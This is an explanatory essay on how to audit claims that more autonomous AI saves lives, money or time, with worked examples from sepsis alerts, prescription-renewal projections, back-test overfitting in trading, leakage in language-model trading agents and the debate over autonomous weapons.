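# Auditing the Benefit Claims Used to Justify More Autonomous AI

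## What a benefit claim says, and what more autonomy adds

Companies, armed forces and governments usually justify giving AI systems more autonomy, meaning more freedom to act without a person involved, by saying that it reduces deaths, costs or errors, or saves time. A benefit claim is a statement that a system improves such an outcome compared with some alternative. People have made these claims about drones, automated trading and clinical AI for years, long enough for outsiders to check some of them.

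President Barack Obama argued in a speech that conventional airpower is far less precise than drones and likely to kill more civilians (White House, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, 2013). The Modern Markets Initiative (2023), an advocacy group for automated trading firms, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that automation has more than halved the cost of trading shares. TechSpot's *A Florida hospital is using Palantir to catch sepsis earlier* (2026) reports that an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has helped save an estimated 886 lives at Tampa General Hospital since August 2022.

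The older systems behind these claims had little in common with a modern AI model. Obama's drones had remote pilots, and early trading programs followed fixed rules that people had written. Their records are useful today as examples of how people make benefit claims and how others check them, but these records do not measure what a current model would do.

### The parts of a complete claim

A reader can check a benefit claim if it states the outcome, the comparator, the population, the denominator, the period, the harms and costs already subtracted, and who did the measuring. Most public claims leave out several of these.

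The outcome in a benefit claim should be what people care about, but often it is a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for what matters. Clairyon (2026), a clinical AI company, announced that its AI agent significantly improves compliance in sepsis care, meaning whether staff follow the recommended treatment steps. Compliance is a surrogate for patient survival. Improving it is useful only so far as it leads to fewer deaths, and that link needs its own evidence. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers mostly measured short-term performance on a task. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patients' health.

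The comparator is the alternative to the AI system, such as current staff, an older tool or no service at all. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team. Deaths were lower with the automatic calls, but this is only a correlation. Staffing, the mix of patients or some other treatment may also have differed, and any of these could lower deaths on its own. In a causal comparison, the groups differ only in the thing being tested, and the surest way to achieve this is to choose at random which patients or cases get the system.

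The trading claim has the same weakness. The Modern Markets Initiative compared the average bid-ask spread in the 1990s, 60 basis points, with the 1 to 2 basis points of 2023. (The spread is the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percent.) Much else changed in markets over that period, including the switch from quoting US share prices in fractions of a dollar to cents. Themis Trading, a broker critical of high-speed trading, objected to a similar industry report for implying that automated traders were the reason costs had fallen.

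A result may also not hold outside the population it was measured in. External validation, which tests a model on data from places or times its developer did not use, can show that the model performs worse than claimed. Epic, which sells medical-record software, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at one academic health system, according to *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026).

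A count of lives saved means little without the number of patients treated. In an earlier announcement, Tampa General Hospital said its sepsis death rate had fallen by 3%, saving close to 200 lives. If that means three percentage points, 200 lives imply about 6,700 sepsis patients. If it means 3% of a death rate of one in five, they imply about 33,000, which is hard to believe for one hospital in so short a time. The percentage-point reading is therefore likelier, but readers have to infer it. By November 2025, the hospital was reporting over 700 lives saved, without a death rate.

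An alert can lower the death rate without saving anyone if it adds mild cases to the number of diagnosed patients. Suppose it prompts doctors to diagnose sepsis in 250 mild cases that would have cleared up unnoticed. Then 100 deaths among 1,000 diagnosed patients become 100 deaths among 1,250, and the death rate falls by a fifth. In war, whether a system appears to save lives can depend on whether we count deaths per strike or total deaths. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that identifies a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. An army that struck every target from the AI system, and killed half as many civilians per strike, would still kill about ninety times as many in a year.

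Net benefit is the gain minus harms, running costs and the cost of human checking. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, saved clinicians five minutes per visit. Lobentanzer reviews a study of 99 clinicians in which documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but time spent on records after hours increased.

The people who measure a benefit often have something to gain from the result. Firms in the Modern Markets Initiative account for about a fifth of daily trading volume in US shares, and their letter asked the SEC to bring in its proposed trading rules one at a time and postpone one of them. Markets Media describes the group as an effort by trading firms to demonstrate the benefits of algorithmic trading. Tampa General published its figure of 700 lives saved in a notice about a hospital ranking and its growing partnership with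 Palantir, whose software runs the alert. Obama was defending strikes that his own administration had ordered, and he conceded a "wide gap" between official and nongovernmental counts of civilian casualties, so independent casualty studies are especially important for drones. A claimant with an interest may still report a true figure, but it chose the outcome, the comparator and the period, and had a reason to choose flattering ones.

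### A vague claim made complete

Suppose a hospital group advertises, "Our AI alert cuts deaths by 13 percent." A complete version of the claim would include details like these. During 2025, four hospitals randomly assigned 40,000 newly admitted adults, half to monitoring with the alert and half to the usual monitoring by staff. Within 30 days of admission, 400 of the 20,000 patients with the alert died, against 460 of the 20,000 without it. That is 20 deaths per 1,000 admissions instead of 23, a difference of 3 (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 5.8). The alert also raised 9,000 false alarms, each of which took a nurse about 15 minutes, and led doctors to give 300 patients antibiotics they did not need. A university team that the vendor did not pay counted these results.

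The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Chance alone will make results differ a little between two groups of 20,000, and the interval indicates how far it could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. So the alert probably saves lives, but the number could be anywhere from three or four a year among 20,000 patients to well over a hundred. Spending 2,250 hours of nursing time is easily justified if the alert saves 60 lives, but if it saves three or four, the hospitals would want to ask what else the nurses could have done with that time.

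Intervals in real studies are often wide as well. In the randomized study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help had the right diagnosis among their top three 12.3 percentage points more often, with an interval of 2.7 to 22.6 points.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and on to the levels of driving automation. Medicine has no standard scale, according to *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026). Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort AI agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer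 who can only watch. For comparing benefit claims, four levels are enough:

- The system advises, and a person decides.
- The system acts after a person approves each action.
- The system acts, and a person reviews each action afterwards.
- The system acts, and a person checks only samples.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. An operator can also change the level over time. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, is designed to reduce doctors' review in stages.

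Obama compared two kinds of weapon, both aimed by people. Even if he was right about remotely piloted drones, his comparison is no evidence that a drone that selects its own targets would kill fewer civilians than a remotely piloted one.

### The marginal benefit of autonomy

The marginal benefit of autonomy is the difference in outcomes between a system at one level of autonomy and the same system one level lower. Anyone proposing to remove a person from a task needs to know this difference, and a study of how well AI assists that person does not measure it.

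Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans read in three ways. A radiologist alone makes 100 errors, a radiologist with AI advice makes 60, and the AI alone makes 80. The clinic can truthfully advertise that AI advice cuts errors by 40 percent, and that the AI alone makes 20 percent fewer errors than the radiologist alone. But if the clinic already uses AI advice and then removes the radiologist, the extra autonomy does harm by raising errors from 60 to 80 per 1,000 scans.

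The result depends on what the radiologist does with the AI's answers. If she corrects 50 of its 80 errors but overrules it in 30 cases where it was right, she ends up with 60 errors. A colleague who corrects only 30 and wrongly overrules 40 ends up with 90. He too does better with AI than without it, so the clinic could still advertise that AI helps its radiologists, even though the AI alone would make only 80 errors.

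*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the gain from AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for the person's mistakes in using it. When the person and the AI know largely the same things, the penalty exceeds that value, so the best arrangement is either the person alone or the AI alone.

Both patterns appear in real data. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. In all six settings, covering 8,723 judgments, assisted clinicians scored better than unassisted ones but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the AI agent alone passed 0.67 percent of tasks, people alone passed 18.89 percent, and the two together passed 31.11 percent. An evaluator who compared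 only people with and without AI would have reported a gain in both fields and missed that the case for keeping the person was strong in coding and weak in the clinical studies. The clinical result comes from reading studies, though, where no patient's care depended on the answer. A newer model can also change the order, so a measured marginal benefit applies only to the version tested.

Advice from an algorithm may also fail to improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random subset of hearings. Seeing the assessment did not change the judge's error rate. The researchers could not observe the algorithm's own error rate directly, because it made no decisions in the trial and a court never learns how people assigned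 cash bail would have behaved if released without it. They instead calculated bounds on the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the judge's, and concluded that the algorithm alone tended to do worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended.

Many studies don't compare AI alone with clinicians using AI. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported results for AI alone. Even where all the figures exist, they may be too imprecise to show whether removing the clinician would help or hurt. For example, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a pooled sensitivity (the share of real fractures found) of 0.89 for AI alone (interval 0.84 to 0.92) and 0.88 for assisted readers (0.87 to 0.92), and the second figure is based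 on three studies.

Even a good three-way comparison leaves out the levels between advice and full independence. A hospital that wants to switch from approving each AI decision to reviewing decisions afterwards needs to compare those two levels, using the same system and similar patients. It is hard to predict how much an approver adds. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two co-authors, participants were less willing to approve strikes based on an AI system's information than on a human intelligence officer's, although legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny. The value of later review depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. A doctor who spots a wrong prescription renewal the next morning can often call the patient before the first dose, but a reviewer who spots a wrong strike can't reverse it.

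## Projections of lives and money saved

Anyone who proposes a system that nobody has used yet can only forecast its benefit. Most projections of lives or money saved multiply several estimates together and subtract the damage the system itself would do:

projected benefit = (size of the problem × share the system could address × uptake × effect per case) − new harms

The size of the problem is the number of deaths, or the amount of money lost, each year. The share the system could address is the proportion of that loss whose cause it can remove. Uptake is the proportion of affected people who would use the system, and the effect per case is the proportion of deaths or costs among those users that it would prevent. New harms are the deaths or costs the system would cause, measured in the same unit.

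### From 125,000 deaths to eight

Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and costs the health system $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions.

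Thirty percent of 125,000 deaths is 37,500. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share is 375. Pavelle gave no figures for uptake or effect, so the next two values are invented. If 10% of the affected patients use the system and it prevents 20% of the deaths among them, it would avert 7.5 deaths a year, before subtracting any new harms. The same calculation reduces $100 billion to $6 million.

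If Pavelle's figures are right, the system could save no more than 375 people in Utah, even if every affected patient used it and it never failed. Anyone who argues that a year's delay causes deaths needs to do the same multiplication, and should not quote the first figure as the death toll. The projection also indicates which assumptions to test, because some change the result much more than others. The alternative values below are invented too.

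| Assumption changed | Deaths averted a year in Utah |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| System addresses 10% of the problem, not 30% | 2.5 |
| Uptake of 2% | 1.5 |
| Uptake of 50% | 37.5 |
| Effect of 5% | 1.9 |
| Effect of 50% | 18.8 |
| All three low values together | 0.1 |
| Both high values together | 94 |

The 30% figure should be tested early. Pavelle's examples of friction were having no refills left and being unable to afford the medicine, and an automatic renewal does not make a drug cheaper. In *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017) estimate that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. A renewal service mainly helps people who were taking a drug and ran out. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking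 Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, but that figure measures workload, and most renewals go through without anyone missing a dose.

The projection of eight deaths averted also depends on comparing the service with no service. A system that prepared each renewal for a doctor to approve might avert almost as many. Autonomy would then prevent only the additional deaths caused by waiting for the doctor, and nobody has projected that number.

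### Where the 125,000 comes from

Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon, kept seeing the 125,000 figure in 2009 while preparing to pitch investors on a company that would help patients keep taking their medicines. She writes on the medical site KevinMD that she traced the citations back from paper to paper. The earliest source she could find was a CDC report on national death statistics, which did not contain the figure. She had suspected it would not, because the CDC compiles those statistics from death certificates, where doctors cannot list a missed medicine as the cause. She used the number in her pitch anyway because respected journals and her competitors were using it. She no longer uses it, but she thinks the true number may be higher, especially if it includes deaths to which missed medicines only contributed.

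The figure is older than the CDC report. *Medication Regimens* (1990), by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), cites an estimate of 125,000 excess deaths a year from patients not following treatment for cardiovascular disease. The inspectors took the estimate, without explaining it, from an article that Peter Lamy published in *The Maryland Pharmacist* in 1988. The number is therefore at least 38 years old, covers only one group of diseases, and reflects the patients and drugs of the 1980s.

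The Merck Manuals' *Adherence to a Medication Regimen* still limits the 125,000 figure to cardiovascular disorders. Pavelle dropped that limit, as have other sources. AJMC's *Medication Nonadherence* (2026), a news article for the managed-care industry, links the figure to nonadherence in general without citing a source in that sentence. *Impact of Social Determinants of Health and Demographics on Refill Requests*, a study of an earlier AI tool that handled refill requests by text message, does the same in its introduction. The CDC review by Neiman and colleagues includes no death figure.

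Other estimates differ widely. Thompson, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, modelled 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease, assuming that half of patients take their medicines poorly. Using 37,000 instead of 125,000 lowers the Utah projection to about two deaths, though the figures are not directly comparable because the 125,000 covers all cardiovascular disease, including strokes. Watanabe, McInnis and Hirsch (2018), in *Cost of Prescription Drug–Related Morbidity and Mortality*, estimated 275,689 deaths a year, but from all poorly managed medication, including side effects and badly chosen drugs. The probabilities in their model were expert opinion from an earlier study, and they looked for data to replace them but found none. Firlik may be right that 125,000 is too low, but nobody seems to have measured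 the true number.

The money figure has a similar history. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, blamed nonadherence for over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses. The same number appears in the Task Force for Compliance's *Noncompliance with Medications* (1994) as an upper limit that includes lost productivity. Neiman and colleagues give $100 billion to $300 billion for direct health care costs. Watanabe and colleagues complain that other researchers widely misdescribe a well-known $290 billion estimate as the cost of nonadherence, when it covers all badly managed medication.

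Even an accurate estimate of what nonadherence costs would overstate the savings from better adherence, because patients who take more medicine also buy more of it. Thompson and colleagues estimated that poor adherence adds $51.9 billion a year to other medical costs but reduces drug spending by $155.8 billion, so perfect adherence would raise health spending by about $104 billion a year. They still counted perfect adherence as a gain because they valued the extra years of healthy life at $242.3 billion. They assumed fairly expensive drugs, and the results would be better with cheap generics. But a renewal service could save lives and still increase spending, so claims about lives and money need separate evidence.

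### Effect per case and new harms

Comparing patients who take their medicines with patients who don't will probably overstate the effect per case, because people who take pills faithfully also tend to look after themselves in other ways. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) describes an analysis of eight placebo-controlled trials in which patients who reliably took a placebo had 44% lower mortality than those who did not. Since the placebo contained no drug, something else about those patients explains the difference. Doctronic would get a better estimate by giving a random half of eligible patients access to its service and comparing the two groups' outcomes. The follow-up would have to be long, since Neiman and colleagues found few studies in which gains in adherence lasted.

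Renewing prescriptions can also do harm. The Office of Inspector General noted that a patient may be better off not taking a drug that a doctor prescribed unnecessarily. Scialli and colleagues report that among heart patients given drugs to suppress abnormal rhythms, those who took them as prescribed had almost three times the odds of dying (interval 1.04 to 8.11). A system that renewed such drugs more reliably could therefore cause more deaths.

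In the Utah example, very rare harms would be enough to cancel the gain. Suppose 50,000 people use the system (this number is also invented), most of whom would have got their renewals anyway. Averting 7.5 deaths would then mean averting about one per 6,700 users, so the system would do net harm if it caused a fatal error in more than one user in 6,700. A small pilot can't rule that out, because when a harm doesn't occur in a group, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about three divided by the size of the group. Doctronic would need about 20,000 users without such a death to exclude a rate of one in 6,700.

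### Correcting a forecast by the record

The people who make these estimates often want the project to go ahead. Optimism bias is the honest tendency to expect a plan to go better than similar plans have gone. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes it from strategic misrepresentation, where forecasters deliberately skew the numbers to win approval. Outsiders often can't tell which of the two affected an estimate.

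Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has promoted a correction called reference class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. As he describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in it. This moves the best guess toward the group's average and widens the range around it. Suppose planners have records of 25 earlier roads, and the typical one cost 20% more than forecast. They would add 20% to the estimate for the next road. To limit the chance of going over budget to one in five, they would instead add the overrun that only a fifth of the earlier roads exceeded, perhaps 45%.

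The UK Treasury and transport department require such additions to cost estimates, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). The report suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends the method for forecasts of benefits as well as costs, and reports that it has been more accurate than conventional forecasting.

A sensible reference class for Doctronic would be earlier attempts to get patients to take their medicines, which have had mixed results. In one review that Scialli and colleagues cite, 74.3% of patients in adherence programmes took their medicines as prescribed, compared with 60.2% in control groups, and the gain shrank over time. A randomized trial of reminder devices found no benefit over the control group. Neiman and colleagues describe an employer that cut or removed patients' charges for two heart drugs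 and saw adherence rise by 3% to 4%. A forecaster would start from this range of results and would then have to lower the estimate further, because these studies measured adherence and the projection is about deaths.

Doctronic could reply that its service is different because it removes an obstacle, while a reminder only prompts people. That may be true, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a forecast for such differences can put the bias back in, and that any adjustment should rest on strong evidence that the project really is better than its predecessors.

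The method is harder to apply to AI systems in general. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes finding good past projects with valid data as the hardest part, and for AI the forecaster needs both the original promise and a later measurement. Lobentanzer's review, which compares vendors' promises with later measurements, is a start. AI models also improve much faster than road-building methods, so forecasts based on older tools may underestimate what a new model can do. The record of older tools is probably a better guide to uptake and staff responses, which depend less on the model.

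### Arkin's projection about weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known projection about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. He argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually spare more civilians than human soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. He reasoned that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It also feels no fear or anger, can quickly combine information from many sensors, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress often do.

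Several of his premises are empirical. One is that soldiers kill a substantial number of civilians because of fear, anger or misperception, which matters because the robot can only prevent deaths with those causes. Another is that the robot recognises civilians at least as well as soldiers do in real combat, with smoke, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to deceive it. He also assumes that commanders are willing to lose expensive robots for the sake of caution, and that the number of attacks does not rise much.

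The evidence is strongest on human failings. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller draws on decades of psychological research into bias, stress and fatigue to argue that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. But because that research is about people, it shows that there is room for improvement, not whether a machine would do better. Heller also compares real soldiers with machines that nobody has built yet. It would be fairer to compare those machines with a soldier who has the same sensors and an AI system advising him.

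Critics mostly attack the premise about recognition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) summarises their case that machines miss the subtle cues distinguishing a civilian from a fighter, or a fighter from one who is surrendering, and may behave unpredictably. Wood replies that the law regulates how armies use weapons, so commanders can restrict where and when they deploy autonomous ones. Ships have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. Wood's reply is a good answer to the charge that such weapons are always unlawful, but it does little to support Arkin's claim, because a weapon can be lawful without saving any civilians.

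Some critics would reject the argument even if every empirical premise were true. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. Counting casualties could not settle that dispute, because Heyns denies that the number of deaths is all that matters.

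The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that weapons that spare soldiers make it easier for democracies to go to war. He thinks critics understate it, because weapons that spare civilians would make war easier still, though he adds that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. In the projection formula, this is a new harm, and it can exceed the gain, as in Shereshevsky's example of an army that strikes far more targets. If a weapon cuts civilian deaths per attack by a fifth, a 25% increase in attacks cancels the benefit.

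## Tests on past data in medicine, trading and targeting

A developer can run a system on stored data, such as old patient records, past share prices or archived images, and count how often it would have been right. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk, but systems tend to score higher on them than in actual use.

Part of the gap comes from tuning to the sample. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck, because some version will happen to fit the quirks of those records. Leakage, where the system's inputs contain information that nobody would have had at the time of the decision, also raises scores. Finally, conditions change between testing and use. Patients may be sicker than those in the records, or a camera may be pointed down at a different angle.

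### Back-test overfitting

A back-test runs a trading strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Traders usually summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government bond, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 8% a year with a standard deviation of 16% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

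*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the best back-test will look when none of the strategies has any skill. One of its examples is a popular rule for holding a share whenever its average price over the last m days is higher than its average over the last n days. Each choice of m and n is a new strategy, and a computer can try thousands.

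Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its back-test will rarely show exactly zero, because returns are noisy. Over y years of data, the measured annual ratio approximately follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. If a researcher tests N independent strategies like this and keeps the best one, its expected Sharpe ratio is approximately:

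(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Z⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718.

For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68. Their sum, weighted by 0.423 and 0.577, is 2.53. For five years of data, we multiply this by 1/√5 (0.447) and get about 1.13. A researcher who tries 100 worthless strategies can therefore expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, even though its expected ratio in future trading is zero.

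| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data that would bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a trading strategy. The limit is strict because it assumes the versions are independent. Two moving-average rules that differ by one day earn almost the same returns, so a thousand such variants may amount to only a few dozen independent trials. But an investor can't correct for the number of versions tried without knowing it, and analysts rarely report it.

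Holding back some of the data does not prevent overfitting, because a researcher who checks 100 strategies against the reserved data and reports the best has overfitted to that data. Bailey and colleagues prefer the approach of Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using data that did not yet exist.

A later correction by Bailey and López de Prado, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares a strategy with the best result that luck would produce, instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and applied the correction using 139 days of test data. The hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of the paper's strategies came close.

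AI makes trials much easier to run, so the number of trials matters more than it used to. *MadEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to search for better trading strategies. The paper calculates that the gains were unlikely to be flukes, given the number of versions tried, but acknowledges that this calculation does not account for changes in market behavior after the test period.

### How back-tested strategies did later

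*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared back-tests with live results for 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the back-tests and 0.31 live, according to LeCompte's summary in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a post on Mathematical Investor, a blog by researchers who study overfitting, reports that the back-tests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in their back-test, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio.

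The financial crisis of 2008 might have caused some of this. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before and after each strategy went live, the median fall in the Sharpe ratio shrank from 72% to 62%, and 65 strategies were still negative. The fall was 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce that pattern, because a complex strategy has more settings to tune.

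The bank strategies' results were probably not pure luck, though. By the formula above, a researcher with 10.7 years of data would need roughly 10,000 independent tries to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.2. The live median of 0.31 also suggests that many of the strategies earned something, but far less than in the back-tests.

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared back-tests of 888 strategies by users of Quantopian, an online trading platform, with at least six months of later data. The back-tested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Strategies whose writers had run more back-tests fell further short of their back-tested results, as the mathematics predicts.

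### Trading agents that may already know the prices

Language models introduce a new kind of leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that a model's training text often includes both the original news about a company and later articles on how its shares reacted. A model that "predicts" a price rise in 2021 may only be repeating training text about 2021.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The researchers compared the agents' performance in half of 2021, which the training data could have covered, with their performance in half of 2024, which came after the training data ended. The Nasdaq-100, the market used in the tests, rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024.

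Two half-years are a small sample, and the periods may have differed in other ways despite their similar market returns. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own method. But they had other evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o and two other models scored between 85% and 93% on four kinds of question about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the agents' news and price data, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

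Newer models have the same problem. In November 2026, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data (*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 2026). Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the confidence interval included zero.

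Leakage can also come from careless handling of dates. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when it could trade only after each headline had appeared. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Matching by date had let the rule trade on them at prices set before the news.

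Even the choice of shares can let information about the future into a test on past data. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of each returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because the list contains the companies that stayed large.

Wang tried to close these leaks by releasing each headline only at its publication time and running each period both with real company names and with disguised ones. In 91 runs, six models traded through a rising market, a falling market, and the crash and rebound of 2020. No run earned a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common investing styles. In the median run, that exposure accounted for 78% of the return. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent.

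*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) presents a similar benchmark for Chinese shares, which also hides company identities. Wang reports that its developers also found that most of the agents' earnings came from market and style exposure. However, Wang tested small to mid-sized models, and the strongest current models might do better.

A live test avoids leakage because future prices cannot be in a model's training data. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) argues that live testing is therefore the most faithful way to assess trading agents. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), even leading models lost money in a live test called DeepFund.

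However, live tests are short. LiveTradeBench covered 50 days, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes an arena that had been running for two months. Over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of an agent with no skill would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Even an agent tested alone would need a ratio of about 4.4 before we could reasonably rule out luck. The same uncertainty applies to losses, so DeepFund's result does not prove that the models lacked skill.

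Running the test again doesn't help, because each trading day happens only once. The same model can also trade differently each time. In Wang's back-tests, two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026.

Wang did find that agents followed instructions reliably. When the prompt told an agent to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its shareholdings fell by about 30 percentage points in all six pairs of runs. A firm could reasonably claim that such an agent carries out a person's strategy, which is a different benefit from choosing profitable shares.

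### The Epic sepsis model

Medical researchers usually report how well a model separates patients with and without a condition as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a sepsis model, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. In the outside validation described earlier, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a score that a hospital might use to trigger alerts, Lobentanzer reports that the model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed about two of every three patients with sepsis.

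One of the outside researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. He did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion. This is leakage, and a hospital gains little from alerts about infections its doctors already suspect.

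Later studies confirmed that Epic's sepsis model did worse outside the company's own tests. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

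Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. So outside testing found a fault, and the developer fixed much of it. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, compared with 95 on the new one.

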